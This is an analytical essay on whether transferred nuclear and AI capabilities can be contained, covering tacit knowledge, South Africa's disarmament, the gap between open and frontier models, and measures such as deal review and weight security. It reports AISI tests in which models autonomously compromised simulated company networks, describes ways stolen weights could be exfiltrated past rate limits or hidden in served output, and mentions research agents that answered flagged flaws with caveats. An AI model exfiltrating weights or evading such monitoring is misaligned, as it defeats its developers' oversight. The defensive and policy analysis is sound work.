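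The third kind of evidence is the closest to a technology transfer. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it with Stalin's full support, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and they afterwards wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build a bomb, which differed from the American one.

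### The material nobody remembered how to make

The United States later lost such a skill itself. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, settled on a plan to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had "kept few records of the process", according to government auditors quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

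GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. Lost knowledge was only one cause. The agency also opened its new Fogbank plant about a year behind schedule and didn't practise in an existing pilot plant as it had planned.

In its own journal, Los Alamos later traced the problem to the new plant purifying one ingredient more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity that the finished material needed. The original workers apparently hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even good records might have left it out. In *Curating the Stockpile*, the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico took the article as proof that officials had exaggerated the problem and only needed to put some emphasis on production. In answers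 published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said its new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the old.

The Americans recovered the skill, but it took about eight years from the decision to the first finished warhead. They also still had old warheads with the original material inside, an advantage that a country starting again from nothing wouldn't have.

### Is it easier the second time?

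An obvious reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that rebuilding is usually faster than inventing. Their own dates give only partial support for this.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
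| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

Every later country took longer than the United States to get its first atomic bomb, but three of the four then moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. The later countries were poorer, and each had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore warn against using these times to judge how hard the bomb was to design. The times would also be a poor guide to how long a country would need to rebuild something it had once made itself.

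The better reply is that later builders know it can be done, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until Hiroshima, then made the bomb its top priority. It also knew from the Americans that a plutonium bomb worked, so it could concentrate on that first. Nobody can take this knowledge back, and it matters a lot to a government deciding whether to spend billions.

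An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that designing an atomic bomb may take less unwritten skill than weapons designers believed. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory gave the task to young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and could use only unclassified sources. The laboratory's experts judged their design credible. But the physicists never had to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building.

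Buying equipment helps with that, though less than one might expect. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and thoroughly studied the published literature. In 1991, after about fifteen years and an Israeli air raid on its reactor, it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't rule out that someone with stolen material could make a crude weapon by taking short cuts.

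Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "uninvent" suggests. They compare tacit knowledge to friction. A government that had to relearn the skills and produce the nuclear material again would need years, and other countries would have a fair chance of noticing before it finished.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered it to stop in February 1990. The Cold War was ending, the fighting on the country's borders was dying down, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations abroad. Critics also suspected that the white government didn't want to leave the bombs to its successor.

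Engineers took South Africa's nuclear bombs apart one at a time, melted down the enriched uranium and returned it to the state atomic energy company. They destroyed the specialised parts and shredded thousands of design documents, while a retired physics professor checked the work for the president. In July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to open its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

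In March 1993, De Klerk told the public, and officially told the inspectors, for the first time that the bombs had existed. The IAEA then brought in weapons specialists, who visited the sites, interviewed staff and examined the remaining parts and papers. They also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The most useful evidence was the enrichment plant's daily operating records, which South Africa had kept. The inspectors used them to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the estimate was consistent with the amount the government had declared.

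This method depends on uranium being hard to make. A plant uses a measurable amount of ore and electricity, and it leaves waste that inspectors can weigh and sample. Copying a file leaves almost no such evidence, which is one reason nobody can show that no copies of deleted weights remain. Even for the bombs, the IAEA acknowledged that it is inherently hard to be sure a country has declared everything. Shredding the designs made them harder to steal, but it also removed papers inspectors could have checked.

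South Africa's weapons staff were harder to deal with than its bombs. The physicist David Albright reported in 1994 that the weapons plant had about 300 employees when the programme ended, about half of whom worked directly on weapons. Many lost their jobs, and sixteen former employees threatened to reveal secrets in a dispute over severance pay. In 2004 South African police searched a factory south of Johannesburg and found equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, packed in eleven shipping containers and meant for Libya. Some of the people involved had earlier worked for South Africa's nuclear programme or supplied it.

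Such cases seem to have been rare. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many people expected its weapons scientists to sell their skills to hostile governments, but Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* treats that exodus as one that never happened.

South Africa also kept the uranium, still about 220 kilograms by recent estimates, under IAEA inspection. In the 1990s it could probably have built another bomb within a few years. It is much less clear that it could today, because most of the people who made the originals have retired or died. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, sees this slow loss of skill as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions that supported the weapons and changing how people think about nuclear weapons. On that view, South Africa had only begun to give up the bomb in 1991, and the decades since without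 a weapons program mattered as much as the dismantling.

### The Tinner files

The factory order for Libya came from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to several countries. His suppliers included a Swiss engineer, Friedrich Tinner, and Tinner's sons Urs and Marco. Swiss authorities investigating the Tinners found a large collection of electronic files that included plans for nuclear weapons.

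In November 2007 the Swiss government decided to destroy the files, and IAEA experts supervised the work. President Pascal Couchepin announced this in May 2008, saying the plans must not reach terrorists or another state. Many Swiss politicians were angry because the files were evidence in a criminal case. Some suspected the real purpose was to hide the family's work for the CIA.

When the Swiss government destroyed the files, it missed even some of its own copies. In 2009 officials found copies of some of the documents in the federal prosecutor's archive. The government then ordered the pages on weapon design destroyed and kept others for the trial.

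Nobody could say what had happened to copies outside Switzerland. The IAEA reported in September 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. Albright warned that year that the network might already have sold the designs. No government is publicly known to have built a bomb from the Tinner files, but this is probably more because enriched uranium is hard to get than because Switzerland shredded its copies.

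The South African and Swiss governments were both willing to destroy what they held, and both let inspectors in. South Africa's result is much more convincing because its capability depended on a material that inspectors could count.

### How much of training a large model is tacit?

The best direct evidence comes from developers' published diaries of training runs. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, along with a logbook of more than 100 pages. The main run used 992 chips for about two months. Engineers restarted it by hand at least 35 times because of hardware faults, and they replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's error suddenly shot up, they went back to an earlier saved version, lowered the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and tried again. Judging by the logbook, they guessed a good deal, much as Collins's laser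 builders did.

Two years later, Meta reported that training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, but that its staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Software handled the rest. The two reports may count interventions differently, but it is clear enough that some of the work the OPT engineers did by hand at night had been turned into code, which can be copied.

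Attempts to repeat published results suggest that written methods still leave things out. After DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the same kind of reinforcement learning on a base model DeepSeek had used in one experiment. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition for schools, but the team's first attempt scored 30 per cent. The team concluded that the paper had probably omitted important details, and developed four changes of its own that raised the score to 50 per cent in about half as many training steps.

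As with the laser, the written instructions weren't enough. But the team published its solution in March 2025, only about two months after R1 came out, and apparently without DeepSeek's help. A failed software experiment uses some computing time, but engineers can change a setting and start again the same day, whereas a bomb designer whose casting cracks has to make a new casting. If that difference holds generally, the need for tacit knowledge slows people down much less in AI than it did in nuclear weapons.

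Experienced people who move together can work very fast. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and two of them had worked on Meta's LLaMA. That September, Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size in Mistral's own tests. Microsoft took longer. It hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024 and didn't release the group's first large language model until August 2025. The delay isn't good evidence about the team's skill, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train.

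A country can also develop the skill at home. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. This suggests that restricting movement between countries wouldn't have kept the skill out of China for long. But about a quarter of the researchers had spent time at American institutions and could have taught the others, so DeepSeek may not have learned everything on its own.

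None of this evidence measures how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from tacit knowledge. The companies with the most advanced models don't publish their logbooks, and the skill needed to run 100,000 chips may be much harder to acquire than any described here.

### Can AI systems supply the missing skill?

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge exists only in people. This may no longer be true in AI, because models now do much of the practical work of building other models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked original authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data.

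Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented chips and internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Human staff had to fix one bug in the software around the model, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

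The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

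So the agents had the engineering skill but lacked the judgement to know when an idea deserved more work. The weapons designers had said something similar about their computer programs. The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine's work on their own question. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of AI development needs this kind of open-ended research. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

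For someone who has received a transferred recipe, engineering may matter more than choosing a promising research question, because the original developer has already chosen one. The recipient still has to get the code running, find out why the error has jumped and decide which settings to change. The study suggests that an agent can now do much of this work, at least on small experiments, but it didn't test a training run on thousands of chips. Claude Fable 5 couldn't reproduce the SDPO result even with the paper, so agents can't yet be relied on to fill every gap in a recipe.

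If this continues, skill will become much harder to lose. A retired engineer's experience disappears unless she has taught someone, but a model that has learned to repair a failing training run is a file that anyone with the weights can store for decades and run again. The long pause on which MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends would then erase little know-how, because people could still learn it from the model afterwards.

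### Does AI share what made rollback possible?

South Africa's programme was small enough for one government to know nearly everyone in it, but thousands of people in several countries have helped to train large AI models, and many of them publish guides for others. The closest parallel in AI is a technique that one laboratory has discovered but not announced. A few dozen people may know it, and if they all stopped working on it, others might not find it for some time. But the laboratory would have to stop before it released a product that showed the technique was possible.

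Building nuclear weapons also requires many things at once. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of them: enriched uranium or plutonium, several kinds of specialist, processing plants, money, and an institution that can manage a huge construction project. A government that gives up any of these can't easily build a bomb. Training a leading AI model requires fairly similar things, with advanced chips in place of uranium, but running a finished model requires far less. Chips also have thousands of ordinary uses, so a country that gave up its most dangerous models would probably still own the machines to run them.

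The third condition is that the holder wants to give the capability up. Private companies can meet this condition, as Meta partly did in November 2021 when it closed Facebook's face recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It had been under pressure from regulators and had paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the system. But it didn't promise to give up the underlying software, and it said face recognition might still be useful for other things. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces. It had deleted the old data, but it still had engineers who could build such a system and billions of users who kept uploading photographs.

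## Does a transferred capability lose its value if nothing more follows?

A government that can't take an AI capability back may be able to wait until it matters less. The original developer usually has something better within months. If officials can keep the recipient from getting the later models, and the chips and staff it would need to build its own, its copy will go out of date. On this view, China hardly needed Meta to forget how Manus's software worked, because most of Manus's lead had gone by August 2026. Cutting off future supplies is also much easier than finding existing copies.

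### How fast the recipient falls behind

Suppose a recipient gets the best model in the world and then loses all further help. From that day it improves at a fraction r of the frontier's pace, where the frontier means the best models anyone has built. After t months the frontier has moved on by t months. The recipient has covered only the ground that the frontier covered in its first rt months, so:

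- gap in months = t − rt = (1 − r)t

A recipient with r = 0.7 falls 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months behind in a year. One that runs its copy and builds nothing has r = 0 and falls a month further behind every month.

The seller can take much longer than a year to regain its old lead. If it was six months ahead before the transfer, it regains that lead after 6 ÷ (1 − r) months, where r is the buyer's rate of progress as a fraction of the seller's.

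| r | Gap after 12 months | Time until a six-month lead returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 1.2 months | 60 months |

Even when the old lead returns, the recipient is better off than if the transfer had never happened. Without the transfer, a recipient with r = 0.7 would have started six months behind and would be 12 months behind after 20 months, rather than six.

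Copying the weights moves the recipient forward once, while know-how, such as a training recipe or an experienced team, raises r, the recipient's rate of progress. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 gains the recipient an extra fifth of a month of progress every month. After 30 months that adds up to six months, the same gain as copying a model that was six months ahead. Waiting is therefore most effective when only weights have moved, and becomes least effective when engineers have moved too.

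### What the current numbers suggest

The most careful recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models covers only hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, takes a model with published weights, finds a closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

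The size of the gap depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the results on longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of those tests.

A shrinking gap means that r was above 1. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the gap fell from about 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year, which makes r about 1 + 2.5 ÷ 12, or 1.2. But Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad, read published research and distil American models, so this estimate doesn't apply to a recipient that governments have cut off. Nobody seems to have measured r for a capable developer without any of these resources, and the case for waiting depends on that number.

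The trend may also have changed since. Neither open model matched the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether later open models will. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, gave mixed evidence. The German broadcaster DW reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. On hacking, though, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this result fits the gap of four to seven months.

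### Would withholding chips widen the gap?

Chips are the supply that governments can most easily withhold, and the difference in computing power between American and Chinese data centres is already very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of well over a million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

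The measured gaps between models are far shorter than the 7 per cent would imply. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 7 per cent of a rival's computing would need almost four halvings, or about 31 months, to match the rival's model. One reason the measured gaps are shorter is that a comparison of two buildings is a poor guide to how much computing each developer can use for training. Another is that Chinese developers have had help from abroad, which a cut-off would remove.

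Huawei probably can't replace that help soon, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

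The shortage lasts only as long as governments keep blocking chip sales. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. It argues for keeping the controls, but its figures also show how quickly a change of policy could raise r again.

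Moonshot may soon test this. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many of those chips. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would halve. A company that had been keeping up with the frontier would have an r of 0.5 and fall six months further behind each year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible gap for Chinese models at up to nine months. Moonshot might use its remaining chips better than it expects, or improve less with each release, so 0.5 is only a rough guess.

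Losing access to new chips has little effect on a recipient's use of a finished model if the recipient already has a machine that can run it.

### Relative and absolute danger

A nine-month gap matters a great deal to a company selling a coding assistant, because its customers can buy a better one elsewhere. The same is true of an air force whose drones have to outmanoeuvre an enemy's. Their advantage is relative to what others have, so it shrinks as others improve.

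Some dangers are absolute, meaning they depend on what a model can do to its target and not on whether a better model exists. An older model can still harm the same targets it could harm before the better one was released.

OpenAI rates its own models' hacking ability against an absolute standard. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model that met this standard would still meet it after a competitor released something stronger, but might not if the owners of those systems made them much harder to attack.

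AISI's tests in 2026 show how quickly a model can fall in rank without becoming harmless. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished before. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that, once given access, the model could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company networks.

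The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also beat a simulated industrial control system that had stopped the first version.

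AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder test that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work. Its builders left no deliberate way in, and the models had to take over the research section without being told how. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

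*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists important limits to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, Windows lacked one of its stronger protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The test therefore doesn't show that these models could break into any given company.

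In less than eight months, the best models went from sometimes beating an undefended network to always beating a fairly well-protected one. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had the world's best hacking model then, but a mediocre one by December. But a company whose network looked like "The Last Ones" in April and hadn't changed since would have been just as exposed to the stolen model in December.

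Older abilities also get cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker than the other models on these networks, but a criminal can afford to try it on many more targets.

There is some evidence that attackers already do this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used well-known weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new abilities. They were working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale,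 and a model doesn't have to be the newest to help with that.

### How long the danger lasts

An absolute danger shrinks when its targets get harder to hurt. For hacking, this means fixing software flaws, installing the fixes, limiting who can reach which systems, and keeping logs to detect intruders. The exposure window is the time between a transfer and an effective defence, so there is no window if the defence is ready before the transfer.

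The ability AISI found in April, attacking a small and weakly defended network unaided, can serve as an example:

- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Suppose that a company read AISI's results and began to improve its defences that day, and that the work takes nine months.
- Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days later. K3 had completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights did come out.
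- On 7 January 2027, 275 days after it started, the company finishes.

The window runs for 164 days, from 27 July to 7 January. If Moonshot had waited until 27 October to release the weights, the window would have been 72 days. If the company had needed only three months, it would have finished on 7 July, before the weights came out. If it had ignored the warning and started on 27 July, its window would have been 274 days.

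A criminal who downloaded K3 on the first day and never got another model would be more than five months further behind the frontier by January. That would not make the company any safer, because it stays exposed until it finishes the work.

The example is simplified, and the nine months is a guess. K3 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview, and some attackers may have had similar help through resellers before July. The window also differs between organisations, and it stays open indefinitely for any that never install updates.

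Defenders have started fixing software flaws in large numbers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI finds many of these flaws, so the capability that creates the danger also helps defenders reduce it. But a published fix only protects machines on which it is installed, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in machines that haven't been updated.

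The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent can try a hundred things and lose nothing if 99 of them fail, but a hospital can't let an agent change its live systems if one change in a hundred might shut them down.

Cutting off a recipient helps indirectly. If the attacker's model never improves, defences finished in January will still hold against it in June. Zero Energy gives some support to this, since its protections stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but failed against the next generation. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in November 2026 would arrive between about March and June 2027, starting a new period of vulnerability for every network like Zero Energy. That gap was measured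 before the latest jumps in capability, so the real date could easily fall outside this range.

For other dangers the window may be much longer. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes vaccines, stockpiles and factories.

### When the model helps to build its successor

So far r has been fixed, but a transferred model can raise it by writing code, running experiments and producing training data for its new owner.

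Suppose the recipient's r is 0.7 when neither side uses AI in its research, and a stolen model then makes the recipient's research 20 per cent faster. If the original developer did not use the model in its own research, r would rise to 0.84, and the recipient would fall behind by 1.9 months a year instead of 3.6. A speed-up of 43 per cent would bring r to 1, and the recipient would not fall behind.

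The original developer has the same model, though, and will soon have a better one. If both sides speed up by 20 per cent, r is 0.7 again. If the developer's next model then makes its research 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI, while the recipient still has the old one, r falls to 0.7 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.56. Without the stolen model, r would be 0.47. The recipient always does better with the model than without it, but the model alone can't keep the recipient level with a developer whose tools keep improving.

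The size of these speed-ups for a real recipient is uncertain. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at judging research ideas. Running agents and their experiments also takes chips that the recipient can't use to train the next model at the same time.

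## What follows for containing dangerous AI capabilities?

A recipient can keep much of the capability it receives, so a government that wants to contain a dangerous capability has to do most of the containment before the transfer. Most of the tools for this already exist, but they all have drawbacks, and people disagree about how long any of them can stay effective.

### Before a deal closes

Meta owned Manus for about five months before putting up a firewall. A government can avoid this by requiring buyers to report a deal and wait for a decision before completing it. Britain has required this since January 2022 for a list of sensitive fields that includes AI, and a deal completed without this step is legally void. Nexperia bought the rest of the Newport factory six months before the rule took effect. The United States requires advance notice for a narrower group of deals, mainly those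 in which the buyer would need an export licence for the target's technology or has a foreign government as a large shareholder.

Competition law is a useful model here because it covers the exchange of information as well as the change of owner. In the European Union, the parties to a large merger must go on acting as separate companies until the European Commission clears it. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for breaking this rule when it bought PT Portugal. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial information from PT Portugal too early. (The courts later reduced the fine slightly.)

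If China had enforced a rule like this against Meta, the company would have spent the 119 days between announcing the purchase and the order waiting. Its engineers would have seen no code, so there would have been nothing to delete. The early investors would still have owned their shares, so nobody would have needed $2 billion to buy them back.

But founders who have moved to Singapore to get away from Chinese regulators may not notify them. China already required investors to report some deals, and it isn't public whether Meta or Manus thought this requirement applied to them. HieFo's founder had already learned EMCORE's methods by working there, so waiting would also have done little to contain that know-how.

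The main drawback of reviewing a deal before it closes is delay. A full CFIUS review can take 105 days. A model that was six months ahead when the parties signed would lose more than half of that lead during such a review. Staff may leave in the meantime, and a start-up short of cash may not survive the wait.

Buyers also want to inspect software before they pay for it, which can give away the secret before any deal exists. Merger lawyers handle this with a "clean team", a few people who see the sensitive material and report only their conclusions. An AI company could do the same by putting its code on a machine in its own office with no network connection. Three or four outside engineers would read the code there, run the model on tests the buyer had chosen, and write a report. The seller's lawyers would remove any secrets from the report before the buyer's managers saw it.

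If outside engineers inspect the product for the buyer and the government then blocks the deal, the buyer's own developers will have learned little more than that the product works. The drawback is that the buyer has to pay for something its own experts haven't seen, and it can't plan how to combine the two products. The outside engineers could still remember a clever technique, so it would be safer for the seller to leave its training recipe out of the inspection.

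### Guarding weights and recipes

Waiting periods don't bind thieves. For them, RAND's 2024 report on model weights proposed five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises:

- SL1 probably stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort.
- SL3 stops criminal gangs and insiders.
- SL4 stops most routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as the intelligence services of large states.
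- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

Developers' public commitments to securing their weights vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had promised protection against criminal gangs and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others had promised nothing in public. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It didn't claim these would stop a determined state. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each of its danger thresholds.

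No developer seems to have published evidence that it has reached SL4. Yet American officials worry most about China, the kind of attacker SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, points out that the laboratories control their own security, so outsiders mostly have to trust what the laboratories say about it.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying V4-Pro's 1.6 terabytes would take about 18.5 days instead of 21 minutes, which gives defenders a fair chance of noticing.

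A popular service has to send out a great deal of text: two terabytes a day if it sends 500 billion tokens at four bytes each. A thief who controlled the servers could hide the whole model in one day's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking the model's output to catch this, with the aim of making a secret theft take days or even years instead of the minutes or hours it takes now.

The higher security levels would be expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American rules for rooms where officials handle classified material, and on tests of whether equipment gives off radio signals that reveal information. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some measures, such as securing the hardware supply, are likely to take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest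 problems in the field.

Letting fewer people copy the weights costs much less, and RAND recommended it in 2024. Researchers can do much of their work through an interface that returns answers and measurements but never the weights themselves, though this gives them less freedom to examine the model's internals when something goes wrong.

A training recipe is harder to lock up because people have to know it to use it. A laboratory can split the recipe among its staff, so that the people who choose the data don't know how their colleagues build the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for treating such techniques much like state secrets, with strict vetting and limits on who knows what.

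Limiting what each researcher knows can reduce the damage from a leak, but it can also slow the work. In the American bomb project, Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, persuaded him to allow fairly open discussion inside the laboratory, because one group might have the answer to another's problem. Los Alamos built a bomb in under three years, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, could describe it to the Soviet Union in detail. An AI laboratory would face the same choice between secrecy and open discussion whenever a training run failed and nobody working on it knew everything that had changed.

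### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also widen access to a model in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write fake news. It published smaller versions first and the full one in November, nine months after the announcement. But by August, two young researchers had trained and published their own full-size copy.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached its critical threshold for hacking. It planned to release the model widely but at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI can still cut off a tester's access because the weights stay on its servers.

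Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over them, and no safeguard trained into a model has yet held up well against people who can alter it. A developer that is unsure can delay publication but can't reverse it, which is a good reason to make open publication the last stage of a release.

Delaying a model's release also harms people, though. Hugging Face's investigators needed a published model when commercial ones refused to help them. Trusted testers also tend to be large organisations, while many of the weakest targets are small. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is important but insufficient, because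 schools, hospitals and small government agencies need help as well.

### When the knowledge itself is dangerous

Staged releases and controls on weights are of limited use when the dangerous thing is an idea. Encryption, the clearest case, relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A shortcut might fit on a few pages, and anyone who learned of it might be able to read secret messages.

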